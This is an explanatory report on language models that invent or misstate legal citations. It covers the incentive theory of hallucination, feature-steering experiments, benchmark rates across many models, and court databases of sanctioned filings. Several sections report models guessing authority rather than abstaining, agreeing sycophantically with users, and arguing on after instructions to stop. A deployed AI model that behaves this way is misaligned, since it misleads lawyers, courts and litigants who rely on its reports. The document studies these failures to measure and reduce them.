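The researchers propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of a citation would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9, or −3 points, and should decline to answer. When the researchers stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models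 scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

Wrong answers should carry a high penalty in legal research. Demir (2026) points out in *Commit or Abstain?* that a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary "I don't know" means one more search for a lawyer. General benchmarks treat the two alike.

This account of post-training is less secure than the mathematics of pretraining. It combines a proof that guessing is the best strategy under certain scoring with an argument that developers optimise for those scores. In the experiment, the researchers added the check to finished models, and nobody trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring to see whether one invented more. Vempala (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, saying that post-training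 makes the problem worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

### What a request for authority does

The prompt also matters. Schwartz got no cases until he asked for them. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. "Show me more cases" has the same effect when there are no more cases. In the training text, legal authority usually follows a request for it, and lawyers seldom publish memos saying they found none.

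Post-training probably adds to this. Developers commonly use people's ratings of answers to train models. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a 2026 guide for life scientists, warns that this produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user and avoid contradiction. A lawyer who asks for support for a position has already shown which answer would please them. Asking the model whether a case is real, as Schwartz did, is a weak test for the same reason. Explicit instructions don't reliably help either. Demir cites research in which models were told to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most argued anyway.

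### How models register familiar names

Training a model to decline to answer would be hard if it had no internal trace of whether a name was familiar. There is good evidence that such traces exist. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once.

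The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The best features worked across all four categories and were in the middle layers of the network. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

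The researchers changed these features directly to test whether they affect the answer. In the chat version of the smallest model, strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could even make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. The model declined far less often when they removed that feature's influence. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

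The researchers found the features in the base model, before any post-training. This suggests that the model already had a signal for what is unfamiliar, and that post-training connected it to declining to answer.

Anthropic studied its own models with similar methods, which it described in 2025 in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Its researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default and that features for known names suppress this default. This can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's longer paper, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to turn off the refusal. A later replication, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extended the work beyond English. In Arabic, Gemma sometimes placed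 the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and its features for known names operated on this false association just as they did on true ones, so they track familiarity rather than accuracy.

None of these experiments used court cases. If the mechanism carries over, invented case names are well suited to defeating it because they consist largely of familiar parts, such as the airline's name in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by running the same experiment on real and invented case names.

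### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, a model can copy a citation from a decision the search found, so it doesn't have to remember the case's volume and page number. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document it has been given, since a statement can be checked against the document and discarded if the two disagree. In practice, models make such errors even when told to use only the document.

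Retrieval can also fail at the search stage. If the search finds nothing useful, the model is left with a request for authority and none to cite, as ChatGPT was when Schwartz used it. Kalai and colleagues note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess then.

A search can also return a real source that is on the right topic but does not apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit, but 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" and citing the first rule would be wrong for this person, but the answer would pass a check that the rule exists and contains the number 30.

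Misrepresented authority also includes relying on a dissent as if it were the ruling, on a decision that a higher court has overturned, or on the law of another state. Finding these errors takes legal judgment. Retrieval removes the main reason language models invent cases but not the reasons they misread them, and the errors that remain are harder for a hurried lawyer to notice.

### Whether invention is inevitable

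Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", though people sometimes cite these proofs as showing that it is. The 2025 paper says hallucination is inevitable only for base models. It describes a trivial program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary also says that models "can abstain when uncertain", and that recognizing the limits of its knowledge can be easier for a small model than a large one. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

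Most of these theorists work for OpenAI, which has an interest in describing hallucination as a problem of incentives that the whole industry shares. But their argument still leaves developers responsible. If invention comes from a choice about when a model should answer, rather than from mathematical necessity, developers make that choice and can change it. The difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini shows how much OpenAI changed it between two models.

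A tool that refused every hard question would be safe but useless, and Taranukhin and Shwartz count a blanket refusal as a failure when the question has a legal answer. For citations, the tool can check a database to see whether a case exists instead of refusing. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting one while the model writes, even if it contains nothing beyond the training data. A chatbot that withheld every citation it could not find in CourtListener would seldom give a lawyer an invented case, but it would also withhold some real ones, perhaps one in ten, judging by the older appeals briefs that Liu and colleagues checked.

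## Controlled tests of models and legal research tools

Researchers have measured how well language models handle legal authority by questioning them directly, with no lawyer, client or deadline involved. The theory of hallucination predicts some false citations in such tests, particularly for obscure cases, but not how many. Measured rates have ranged from zero to more than half.

### Early tests and "hallucination-free" tools

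The first systematic study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, tested general-purpose models on questions about real American federal cases. According to Demir, the models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries. That figure includes errors other than invented citations. In one task, the researchers supplied the citation and year of a real case and asked for its main holding, so a wrong answer misdescribed a real case.

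The scoring of that task was also lenient, because the researchers counted a hallucination only when two answers to the same question disagreed. Liu and colleagues later checked one answer for each of 300 of the cases by hand in Westlaw. The original method had passed 115 of these answers, but only 42 of the 300 were right, so at least 73 answers were consistent but wrong. Having a model answer twice, as Kalai and colleagues did in their experiment, would not have caught those.

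Legal publishers offered retrieval as the remedy. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues ran a preregistered test of commercial research tools that use retrieval. Demir reports that the tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues name Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research among the tools that vendors marketed as "hallucination-free".

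A vendor might defend the phrase "hallucination-free" by saying that its tool links only to real documents, but a lawyer will probably take the phrase to cover what the tool writes about those documents too. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin compared vendors' past and present marketing and found the main vendors a bit more cautious, though most still overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

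### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing what lawyers and litigants do, because they asked models for whole court documents. They wrote their 92 prompts by working backwards from filings that contained AI-generated false citations. They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free ChatGPT users. One prompt concerns a woman who wants to sue without paying the court's filing fee. A magistrate judge has recommended denying her request. The prompt lists her reasons for objecting and includes the instruction, "Cite relevant cases to support the objection."

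The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases. One document cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* appears. The researchers did not count misstated holdings, so the results are a minimum for all types of error.

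The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release. It later rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

A rate per citation makes the risk look smaller than it is for someone filing a whole document. If each model answered each prompt once, the test produced 736 documents with about 11 citations each. Suppose every citation has the same independent chance r of being false. The chance that a document contains at least one false citation is then 1 − (1 − r)¹¹, which comes to:

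- 96% for GPT-3.5
- 13% for the best GPT-4o release
- 53% for GPT-5.1

These figures are rough. Newer models put more citations in each document, which would raise the figure for GPT-5.1. If the false citations were concentrated in a few documents, all three figures would be lower.

Newer models also cite less famous cases. Later courts had cited the median case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for GPT-4o, the lowest of any model. The data don't suggest that this change caused the rise in errors. Models should be less accurate about little-cited cases, yet GPT-4o had the lowest error rate. Something else must have changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but the experiment was not designed to identify it.

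There are three reasons to be careful with these rates. The prompts came from filings in which a model had already gone wrong, so they may be harder than ordinary legal drafting. Liu and colleagues also stress in their summary that they tested free models, and they suggest that providers could switch users to a more advanced model for high-stakes legal questions. A firm that pays for a better model may see fewer false cases. Finally, neither the description of the experiment nor the appendix on its prompts states whether the models could search the web. If they could not, they were answering from memory, and a user with search turned on would probably do better.

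Even so, the test rules out a badly run office as the reason the false citations were in the draft. The prompts describe real kinds of disputes, but no law firm took part, and they appeared anyway.

### Choosing a holding when none is right

ChatGPT did not tell Schwartz that the cases he asked for did not exist. Demir ran a controlled test of that situation with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. In each passage, the court cites a case and states its holding in parentheses. The test hides the holding and offers five candidates: the one the court wrote and four similarly worded holdings from other citations.

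Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere, so that "none" became the correct answer. In one item, the passage warns against inventing a remedy in hindsight and cites *In re Bernal*. The replacement holding was about claims and remedies pursued too late, and all six generative models Demir tested chose it.

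| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The models usually answered when they should have declined, and almost never made the opposite error. Kalai and colleagues would expect this from models whose developers compete on tests that reward guessing. When Demir showed the strongest models only a case's citation, without the passage, they picked its holding about three times in four, so gaps in legal knowledge are not the whole explanation.

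Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, still chose a holding in 30.1% of the items that had no correct one. But it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the items that had a correct holding, so a lawyer relying on it would do many unnecessary searches.

The test is limited as evidence about fabrication because every option was a real holding, so a wrong choice corresponds to misrepresented authority rather than an invented case. The generative models were also mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning before the answer. A flagship model with time to reason could do better. But the test does show that several companies' models, most of them current in October 2026, still lean towards giving an authority when there is none to give.

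### The wrong rule and the rule that does not exist

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on the law of Colombia, a civil-law country, where legal argument rests more on codes and statutes than it does in the United States. Law students and legal staff wrote 1,042 questions, and experts reviewed them. The models had no internet access. For 350 of the questions, the researchers examined every legal rule that a model cited by number, 5,140 citations in all. GPT-5.4 sorted them into three groups:

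- 53.2% were correct.
- 45.2% were real rules that did not support the answer.
- 1.6% did not exist.

GPT-5.4 graded the citations of 15 models, including its own. To check its grading, a legal team reviewed a sample rule by rule without seeing its verdicts. The team agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation, and whenever GPT-5.4 reported one, the team found one too. GPT-5.4 ranked first, with 90.3% of its citations correct, and Nvidia's Nemotron 49B ranked last, with 23.1%. GPT-5.4 does not seem to have favoured its own answers, since the human graders found that it marked them slightly more harshly than the other models' answers.

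The 1.6% figure is probably lower than GPT-5.1's 6.57% on American cases largely because of how statutes are numbered, so it is weak evidence that these models rarely invent law. The articles in a 2,000-article code are numbered consecutively, so a model that guesses a number in that range always lands on a real article. In American case reporters, if a volume of 1,400 pages contains 150 decisions, a random page number is the start of a decision only about 11% of the time, and the case name would still have to match. A guess therefore tends to produce a wrong rule in Colombia and a non-existent case in the United States.

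If that is right, the 45.2% is more relevant than the 1.6% to whether models guess, and American courts' reports of invented cases may partly reflect a citation system that makes guesses easy to expose.

Colombian users get little warning of errors from the way an answer reads. Manrique and colleagues scored 11,055 free-text answers for how directly they addressed the question and for whether they were correct, and the two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). The models did worst on exact facts. The hardest question was which judge had written a particular 2025 ruling, though some of the models were probably trained before that ruling existed.

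Models from different companies also shared mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, the models that got an item wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap comes from the questions, a few of which referred to documents the models had not received. Still, a lawyer who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first may get the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%, because the models often failed together.

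### Models from late 2026, with and without search

The newest models cite nonexistent law much less often. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions, with results as of November 13, 2026. Each model received the facts of a dispute and had to give the outcome, the reasoning and the applicable sections of law. The researchers checked the cited sections against a database of Thai statutes, including repealed ones, and excluded any citation they could not confirm or rule out this way.

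They first had the models answer from memory:

| Model | Non-existent sections cited from memory |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 of 3,692 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4 of 4,489 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% |

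Claude Fable 5.1 invented no sections in 6,157 attempts, so its true rate on questions like these is probably below 0.05%. Across all 33 models, about four-fifths of the false citations named a law that is not in the Thai statute book, rather than just a wrong section number, and most of those came from two small Nemotron models.

The researchers then gave every model a tool for searching the law in force at the time of each case. With it, all 13 proprietary models invented sections rarely or never. These included GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a version of GLM trained for legal work, which had invented 11.1% of its citations from memory. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, an open model trained on Thai legal text, had the tool but never ran a search, and it invented 19.4% of the sections it cited. Its extra legal training did not help and may have done harm, since the model it was built from did search.

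I don't think this shows that the problem is over for American case law, even for people who use the best models.

The Thai database covers 106,041 sections of statute, while CourtListener holds about 18 million case citations, many to rarely cited decisions. A model can memorise the Thai statutes far more easily than the American citations. The newest model Liu and colleagues tested dates from late 2025, so their rates of invented American cases come from older software than a lawyer would use today.

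Search also leaves other errors uncorrected. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model in the Thai test, scored 7.40 out of 10 from memory, 7.78 with the search tool, and only 8.04 when Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave it the sections the court had relied on. It lost the remaining points in applying the law to the facts.

American results support the same conclusion. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents 413 expert-written questions on American law. An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the experts' list and its cited authorities were verified. The strongest agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions. One missing authority was enough to fail an answer, so the 57.1% failure rate is not a fabrication rate. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) found that models accepted some claims that a legal opinion did not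 support, even though the models had its full text.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The researchers counted different things, so their headline figures do not show that ChatGPT is safer than Lexis or that Colombian law is safer than American law.

| Test | What the researchers counted | What they treated as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Queries about American law | A hallucinated answer | At least 58% |
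| Magesh and colleagues | Queries to commercial research tools | A hallucinated answer | 17% to 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Case citations in drafted documents | No such case, or name and number do not match | 1.23% to about 25% |
| Demir | Questions with the right holding removed | Choosing any holding | 38% to 86% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Numbered citations to Colombian law | No such rule | 1.6% on average |
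| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Citations to Thai statutes, from memory | No such law or section | 0% to 53% |

The same output can give rates that differ several times over, depending on whether a study counts citations or documents. By the rough calculation above, GPT-5.1's rate is 6.57% of citations but about 53% of documents.

The measured hallucination rate depends just as much on the database used for checking. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) had four commercial models answer 100 questions on Ukrainian law and looked up the articles they cited in a collection of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. In May 2026 the collection covered about 33,000 decisions, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations seemed to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later, when it covered 58 million decisions, Ovcharov checked the same answers again and the rate was between 0.1% and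 1.1%.

All 54 citations missing from the smaller collection were real articles. The order of the models also changed, with Claude Haiku 4.5 dropping from first to third, and the differences between models were too small to be reliable in either round. Ovcharov points out that the original 15% to 21% looked like independent confirmation of the older figure for commercial tools, 17% to 33%, because the two ranges were close. Specialists disagree about what that older figure, the best known in the field, measures. Ovcharov describes it as a rate of fabricated citations, whereas Manrique and colleagues describe it as a rate of incorrect answers, which would include a tool misreading a real case.

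Comparisons within one test are much safer, since every model faces the same questions and the same checking. Models from several companies cite law that does not exist, which rules out a fault in one product, but the Thai rates range from zero to 53%. The general claim that language models invent citations is therefore true, but it leaves out how much they differ. If a much safer model was available, a firm's choice of model is part of the explanation for what went wrong.

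Lower rates of false citations also make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose a lawyer checks four randomly chosen citations in each draft. The chance of finding a false one in the first draft is 68% at GPT-3.5's rate, 24% at GPT-5.1's, and 5% at that of the best GPT-4o release. At GPT-3.5's rate, the lawyer soon learns to distrust the tool. At the lowest rate, the lawyer could check ten drafts this way and still have a 61% chance of never finding a false citation.

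## What the court databases show about firms, countries and tools

The fullest source on who files false citations is a list kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. He started it in the spring of 2025 after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. He told Robert that he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The list held 912 cases in late January 2026, 1,455 in mid-May and 2,334 in November.

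### What counts as an entry

Charlotin adds a case when a court or tribunal finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, and does more than mention AI in passing. An accusation from the opposing party is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, and describes these as a judgment call. Other entries also involve some judgment. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal case in Kansas, the court never established whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin lists it with a note that his own citation checker found at least two.

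Each entry gives the court, date, type of party, tool, kind of false material, outcome and any fine. Some entries don't involve citations. In one of the earliest, from April 2023, a Brazilian lawyer filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT in an election case, and the court fined the lawyer 2,604 reais.

An entry does not always mean a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells American legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 matters. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, while others ended in a warning or an order to explain.

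In the same download, the United States accounts for 1,492 matters, or 68%. Self-represented litigants are responsible for 885 of those (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%), with experts, judges and prosecutors making up most of the rest. The split was similar a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn downloaded the list and it contained 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers.

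Of the 50 most recent matters on Charlotin's list in late January 2026, 47 included at least one invented case. Twenty-four included a false quotation or a misrepresented source, and all but three of those also included an invented case. By contrast, models tested on Colombian law cited the wrong rule far more often than a nonexistent one. The difference may be partly because courts spot invented cases more easily than other errors.

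Legal publishers' own tallies offer a rough check on the total. In early June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058 American matters, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw with a warning about unverifiable citations. Federal courts produced about 68% of Charlotin's matters, 76% of the decisions on Lexis and 81% on Westlaw. The totals are close enough to suggest that the lists don't cover very different things, but they must overlap heavily, and all of them depend on a court having written about the problem.

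Several of those who count these cases also have a commercial interest in the problem. Charlotin offers his citation checker to lawyers, and Vaquill sells data for verifying citations. That interest matters less than it would for an opinion survey, because anyone can look up the court decision behind an entry.

### Small firms and large ones

Charlotin's database does not record firm size, so Pfefferkorn looked it up. She started with every American matter in the database involving a lawyer or paralegal up to October 7, 2025, and removed one duplicate and two matters that actually involved self-represented litigants, which left 114. She then read the court orders, identified the lawyers' firms from the orders or dockets, and took the number of lawyers from firm websites and industry directories. If a lawyer had no website and the firm had a name like "Law Office of Jane Smith", she assumed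 a solo practice. When a case involved two firms, she counted both unless the court blamed only one, so the 114 cases produced 129 firms and government offices.

About 90% of these were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers, but most American lawyers in private practice work in small offices, so that figure alone doesn't show that small practices are much more likely to file fabricated citations. Carson and Park's *The Lawyer Statistical Report* counted 690,988 private practitioners in 2005, nearly half of whom worked alone. The table compares their figures with Pfefferkorn's, leaving out her two government offices. A ratio above 1 means that a group is overrepresented relative to its share of lawyers.

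| Firm size | Firms in Pfefferkorn's sample | Share of sample | Share of private lawyers in 2005 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 51% | 49% | 1.05 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% | 25% to 31% | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% | 4% to 10% | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 6% | 16% | 0.34 |

(Some shares are ranges because Carson and Park divided firms at 20 and 50 lawyers rather than at 25.)

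Solo practitioners appear about as often as expected from their numbers, but large firms appear less often than expected. If failures were proportional to the number of lawyers, about 20 of the 127 firms would have had more than 100 lawyers. Only seven did, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The base figures are two decades old, and large firms have grown since. The State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019) gives newer figures for that state, reporting that 21% of active lawyers practised alone and 37% worked in law firms. Solo lawyers were about 36% of private practice there, and lawyers in firms of more than 100 were about 20%. If the whole country now looked like California, the ratio for solo practices would rise to 1.4 and the ratio for the largest firms would fall to 0.28. Large firms are therefore under-represented with either set of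 base figures, but whether solo lawyers are over-represented depends on the set used.

The rate also depends on whether one counts lawyers or firms. Only 411 firms had more than 100 lawyers in 2005, so seven incidents among them would be about one firm in 59, compared with about one in 5,200 for solo practices. Although 90% of the firms on the list are small, large firms are not safe, because any of a firm's hundreds of lawyers could make the mistake.

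Lawyers at large firms appear only a third as often as their numbers predict. They may have more people to check a brief, or better research subscriptions. But many of them work on deals and never file anything in court, which would lower their share even if their briefs were no more reliable. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files, and none of these sources has that number.

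Pfefferkorn also found that the plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 of the 114 cases and the defendant's in 35. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and probate. She describes the typical case as one in which a solo or small practice used ChatGPT while representing a plaintiff.

The five lawyers who appear more than once all worked alone or in small firms, and they account for 12 of the 114 cases. If every private practitioner had been equally likely to be caught, we would expect about 0.01 repeats in a sample this size. Even if only one lawyer in a hundred drafted with AI carelessly enough to be at risk, we would expect about one. The risk is therefore concentrated in some lawyers, which a pure version of the model hypothesis would not predict. However, one of the five had four cases within a month, and these could come from a single bad habit that lasted until the first court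 noticed it.

The main weakness of Pfefferkorn's study is its age. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers is about five times as large as her sample, so the firms that have filed fabricated citations since then could have a different mix of sizes. Lawyers have also adopted AI quickly since her study, and late adopters may differ from early ones.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

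About a third of the cases in Charlotin's database come from outside the United States. His entries for two weeks of January 2026 include lawyers in Tel Aviv, Nazareth and the Chilean city of Concepción, and people representing themselves before tax tribunals in Britain and Australia. He told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain in the United States, so his list is a poor basis for ranking countries.

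Other researchers have made separate counts for Canada and the United Kingdom. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published decisions from January 2024 to March 10, 2026, and found 111, from 42 courts and tribunals, that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. The actual number is probably higher, because in 54 of the decisions the court did not identify the false citations. Self-represented litigants had filed the false citations in 87 of the 111 decisions (78%).

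The Canadian count has an advantage over Charlotin's for studying cause because it is not limited to decisions about AI. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who now builds a citation checker, also searched for language that judges use when they cannot find a cited case, whatever its origin. In 82 of the 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had invented the cases. In the other 29, nobody established where the cases came from. A language model probably invented many of those too, but people may have made some up without AI. His search does not cover decisions from before ChatGPT, so it can't show how often people invented cases then.

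*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee, a barrister, had known of two or three British cases in February 2025. His collection is looser than the others because it includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, along with related false citations. He provisionally classifies 64% of entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or law-firm teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24% of entries, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as tax and immigration, accounts for 21%.

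The United States stands out less after adjusting for population, with roughly 4.4 matters per million people, compared with 2.7 in Canada and 1.4 in the United Kingdom. The Canadian count also stops seven months before the American one. Canadian courts flagged 24 cases in the first ten weeks of 2026, and if they had continued at that pace, Canada would have reached the American rate by October. These comparisons are very rough because the three lists have different rules, but they give little reason to think that American lawyers or courts are the main cause of the problem.

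People without lawyers are the largest group in all three countries, at 59%, 78% and 64%. Lee warns against reading his percentages as each group's error rate. The same caution applies to the other two lists, because nobody has counted how many court papers each group writes with AI.

### Which tools the courts named

Most court decisions do not identify the tool used. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 321 that marked the tool "Implied", 145 that marked it "Unidentified", and only 117 that named one. The table shows those 117 alongside the 34 cases in which Pfefferkorn could identify a tool a year earlier. Some cases appear in more than one row because the lawyer used several tools.

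| Tool | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 (34 cases) | Vaquill, October 2026 (117 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | 18 | About 57 |
| Claude | 5 | 14 |
| Copilot | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 3 |
| Products sold to lawyers | Westlaw 6, Lexis 3, others | Roughly 30 to 40 |

ChatGPT accounts for about half of the cases where the tool is named, in both columns. Whether that is a lot depends on how many lawyers use it. The State Bar of Texas reports in *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of Texas lawyers now use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those users, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw or its AI assistant, CoCounsel.

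In Pfefferkorn's sample, ChatGPT comes up 18 times and Westlaw or CoCounsel seven times. If mentions were proportional to the number of users in Texas, those 25 would split about 17 to 8. ChatGPT's lead therefore seems to reflect its popularity, and there is no sign in the court cases that Westlaw's tools are safer in practice. That is surprising, because theory and tests both suggest that retrieval should reduce invented citations. But the comparison is weak. A 2026 survey of one state may not describe the whole country in earlier years, and many lawyers who use ChatGPT may use it for emails rather than briefs. The tool named in a court order also may not be the one that made the mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 appeals case, the lawyer named the research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, and according to Vaquill the court did not find which one had produced the errors.

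### A brief drafted in Westlaw

The court record is much clearer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal over a sentence for drug trafficking in Kentucky. The court had appointed Steven Howe to represent the defendant, who could not afford a lawyer. The judges first became suspicious because the file containing Howe's main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited. One was supposedly from the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others from two real Sixth Circuit decisions. The judges searched for the same wording elsewhere, in case he had mixed up his sources, and found nothing. The brief was also wrong about what the decisions held. It described *Washington* as reversing a longer sentence for a leading role in the crime, although the court had upheld it.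 It quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he did.

Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked in the same file for six hours, and later prepared the reply brief the same way. His office had acquired the program in August 2025, and he had never used it for an appeals brief before. He accepted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs over.

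Every case Howe cited was real, as expected from a tool with retrieval. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have approved this brief.

The court held Howe responsible and ruled that his use of real authorities did not excuse him. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the same events as *Incident 1572*, under a title that identifies Westlaw CoCounsel as the source of the false quotations. Both descriptions are accurate, so a count of failures by tool and a count by lawyer can easily assign the same event to different causes.

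A lawyer who relies on a professional research service can also cite a nonexistent case, and may not be penalised for it. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that does not exist. According to Charlotin's summary of the January 2026 ruling, the federal court in California attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, found no recklessness or bad faith, and denied the request for sanctions.

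### One defective product

The list doesn't show whether a single bad product explains most of the failures, because many entries don't name a tool. ChatGPT would account for about 90% of the American lawyers on the list if all of those entries involved it, and about 10% if none did. Even in the first case, withdrawing ChatGPT would not have prevented all the failures, because some 60 entries name only other tools.

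There are fewer separate models than brands. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, and Pfefferkorn counted one legal drafting app as ChatGPT because it ran on ChatGPT. But Anthropic and Google train their own models, Claude and Gemini. The court cases involving those two, together with the controlled tests, make it very unlikely that a fault specific to one company explains the fabricated citations.

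The list of tools does not show whether the cause is a weakness common to language models or lawyers' habit of trusting them. Lawyers at a firm that bans ChatGPT and buys a legal product instead may keep that habit, and Howe's brief is an example of what can result.

### Whether the failure is equally common everywhere

A law librarian writing for UNC Law Library read many of the American decisions and concluded that the problem is widespread and "does not discriminate". People often make the stronger claim that the failure occurs at every size of firm, in every country and at every level of diligence, and use it to argue that the models must be to blame.

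It is nearly true that fabricated citations occur at firms of every size, since Pfefferkorn found incidents in every size band except 701 to 1,000 lawyers. Big firms abroad have had them too, including the international firm Pinsent Masons, which referred itself to the regulator of English solicitors, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). Government lawyers have also been involved. Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in October 2025, but by January 2026 Charlotin had added one from California. Large-firm lawyers are underrepresented threefold, however, which is evidence that incidents are not equally frequent across firm sizes.

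The subject of the case doesn't seem to matter much. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 135 contract cases, 76 injury and other tort cases, 68 civil rights cases and 61 employment cases. Contract disputes may lead simply because they are so common.

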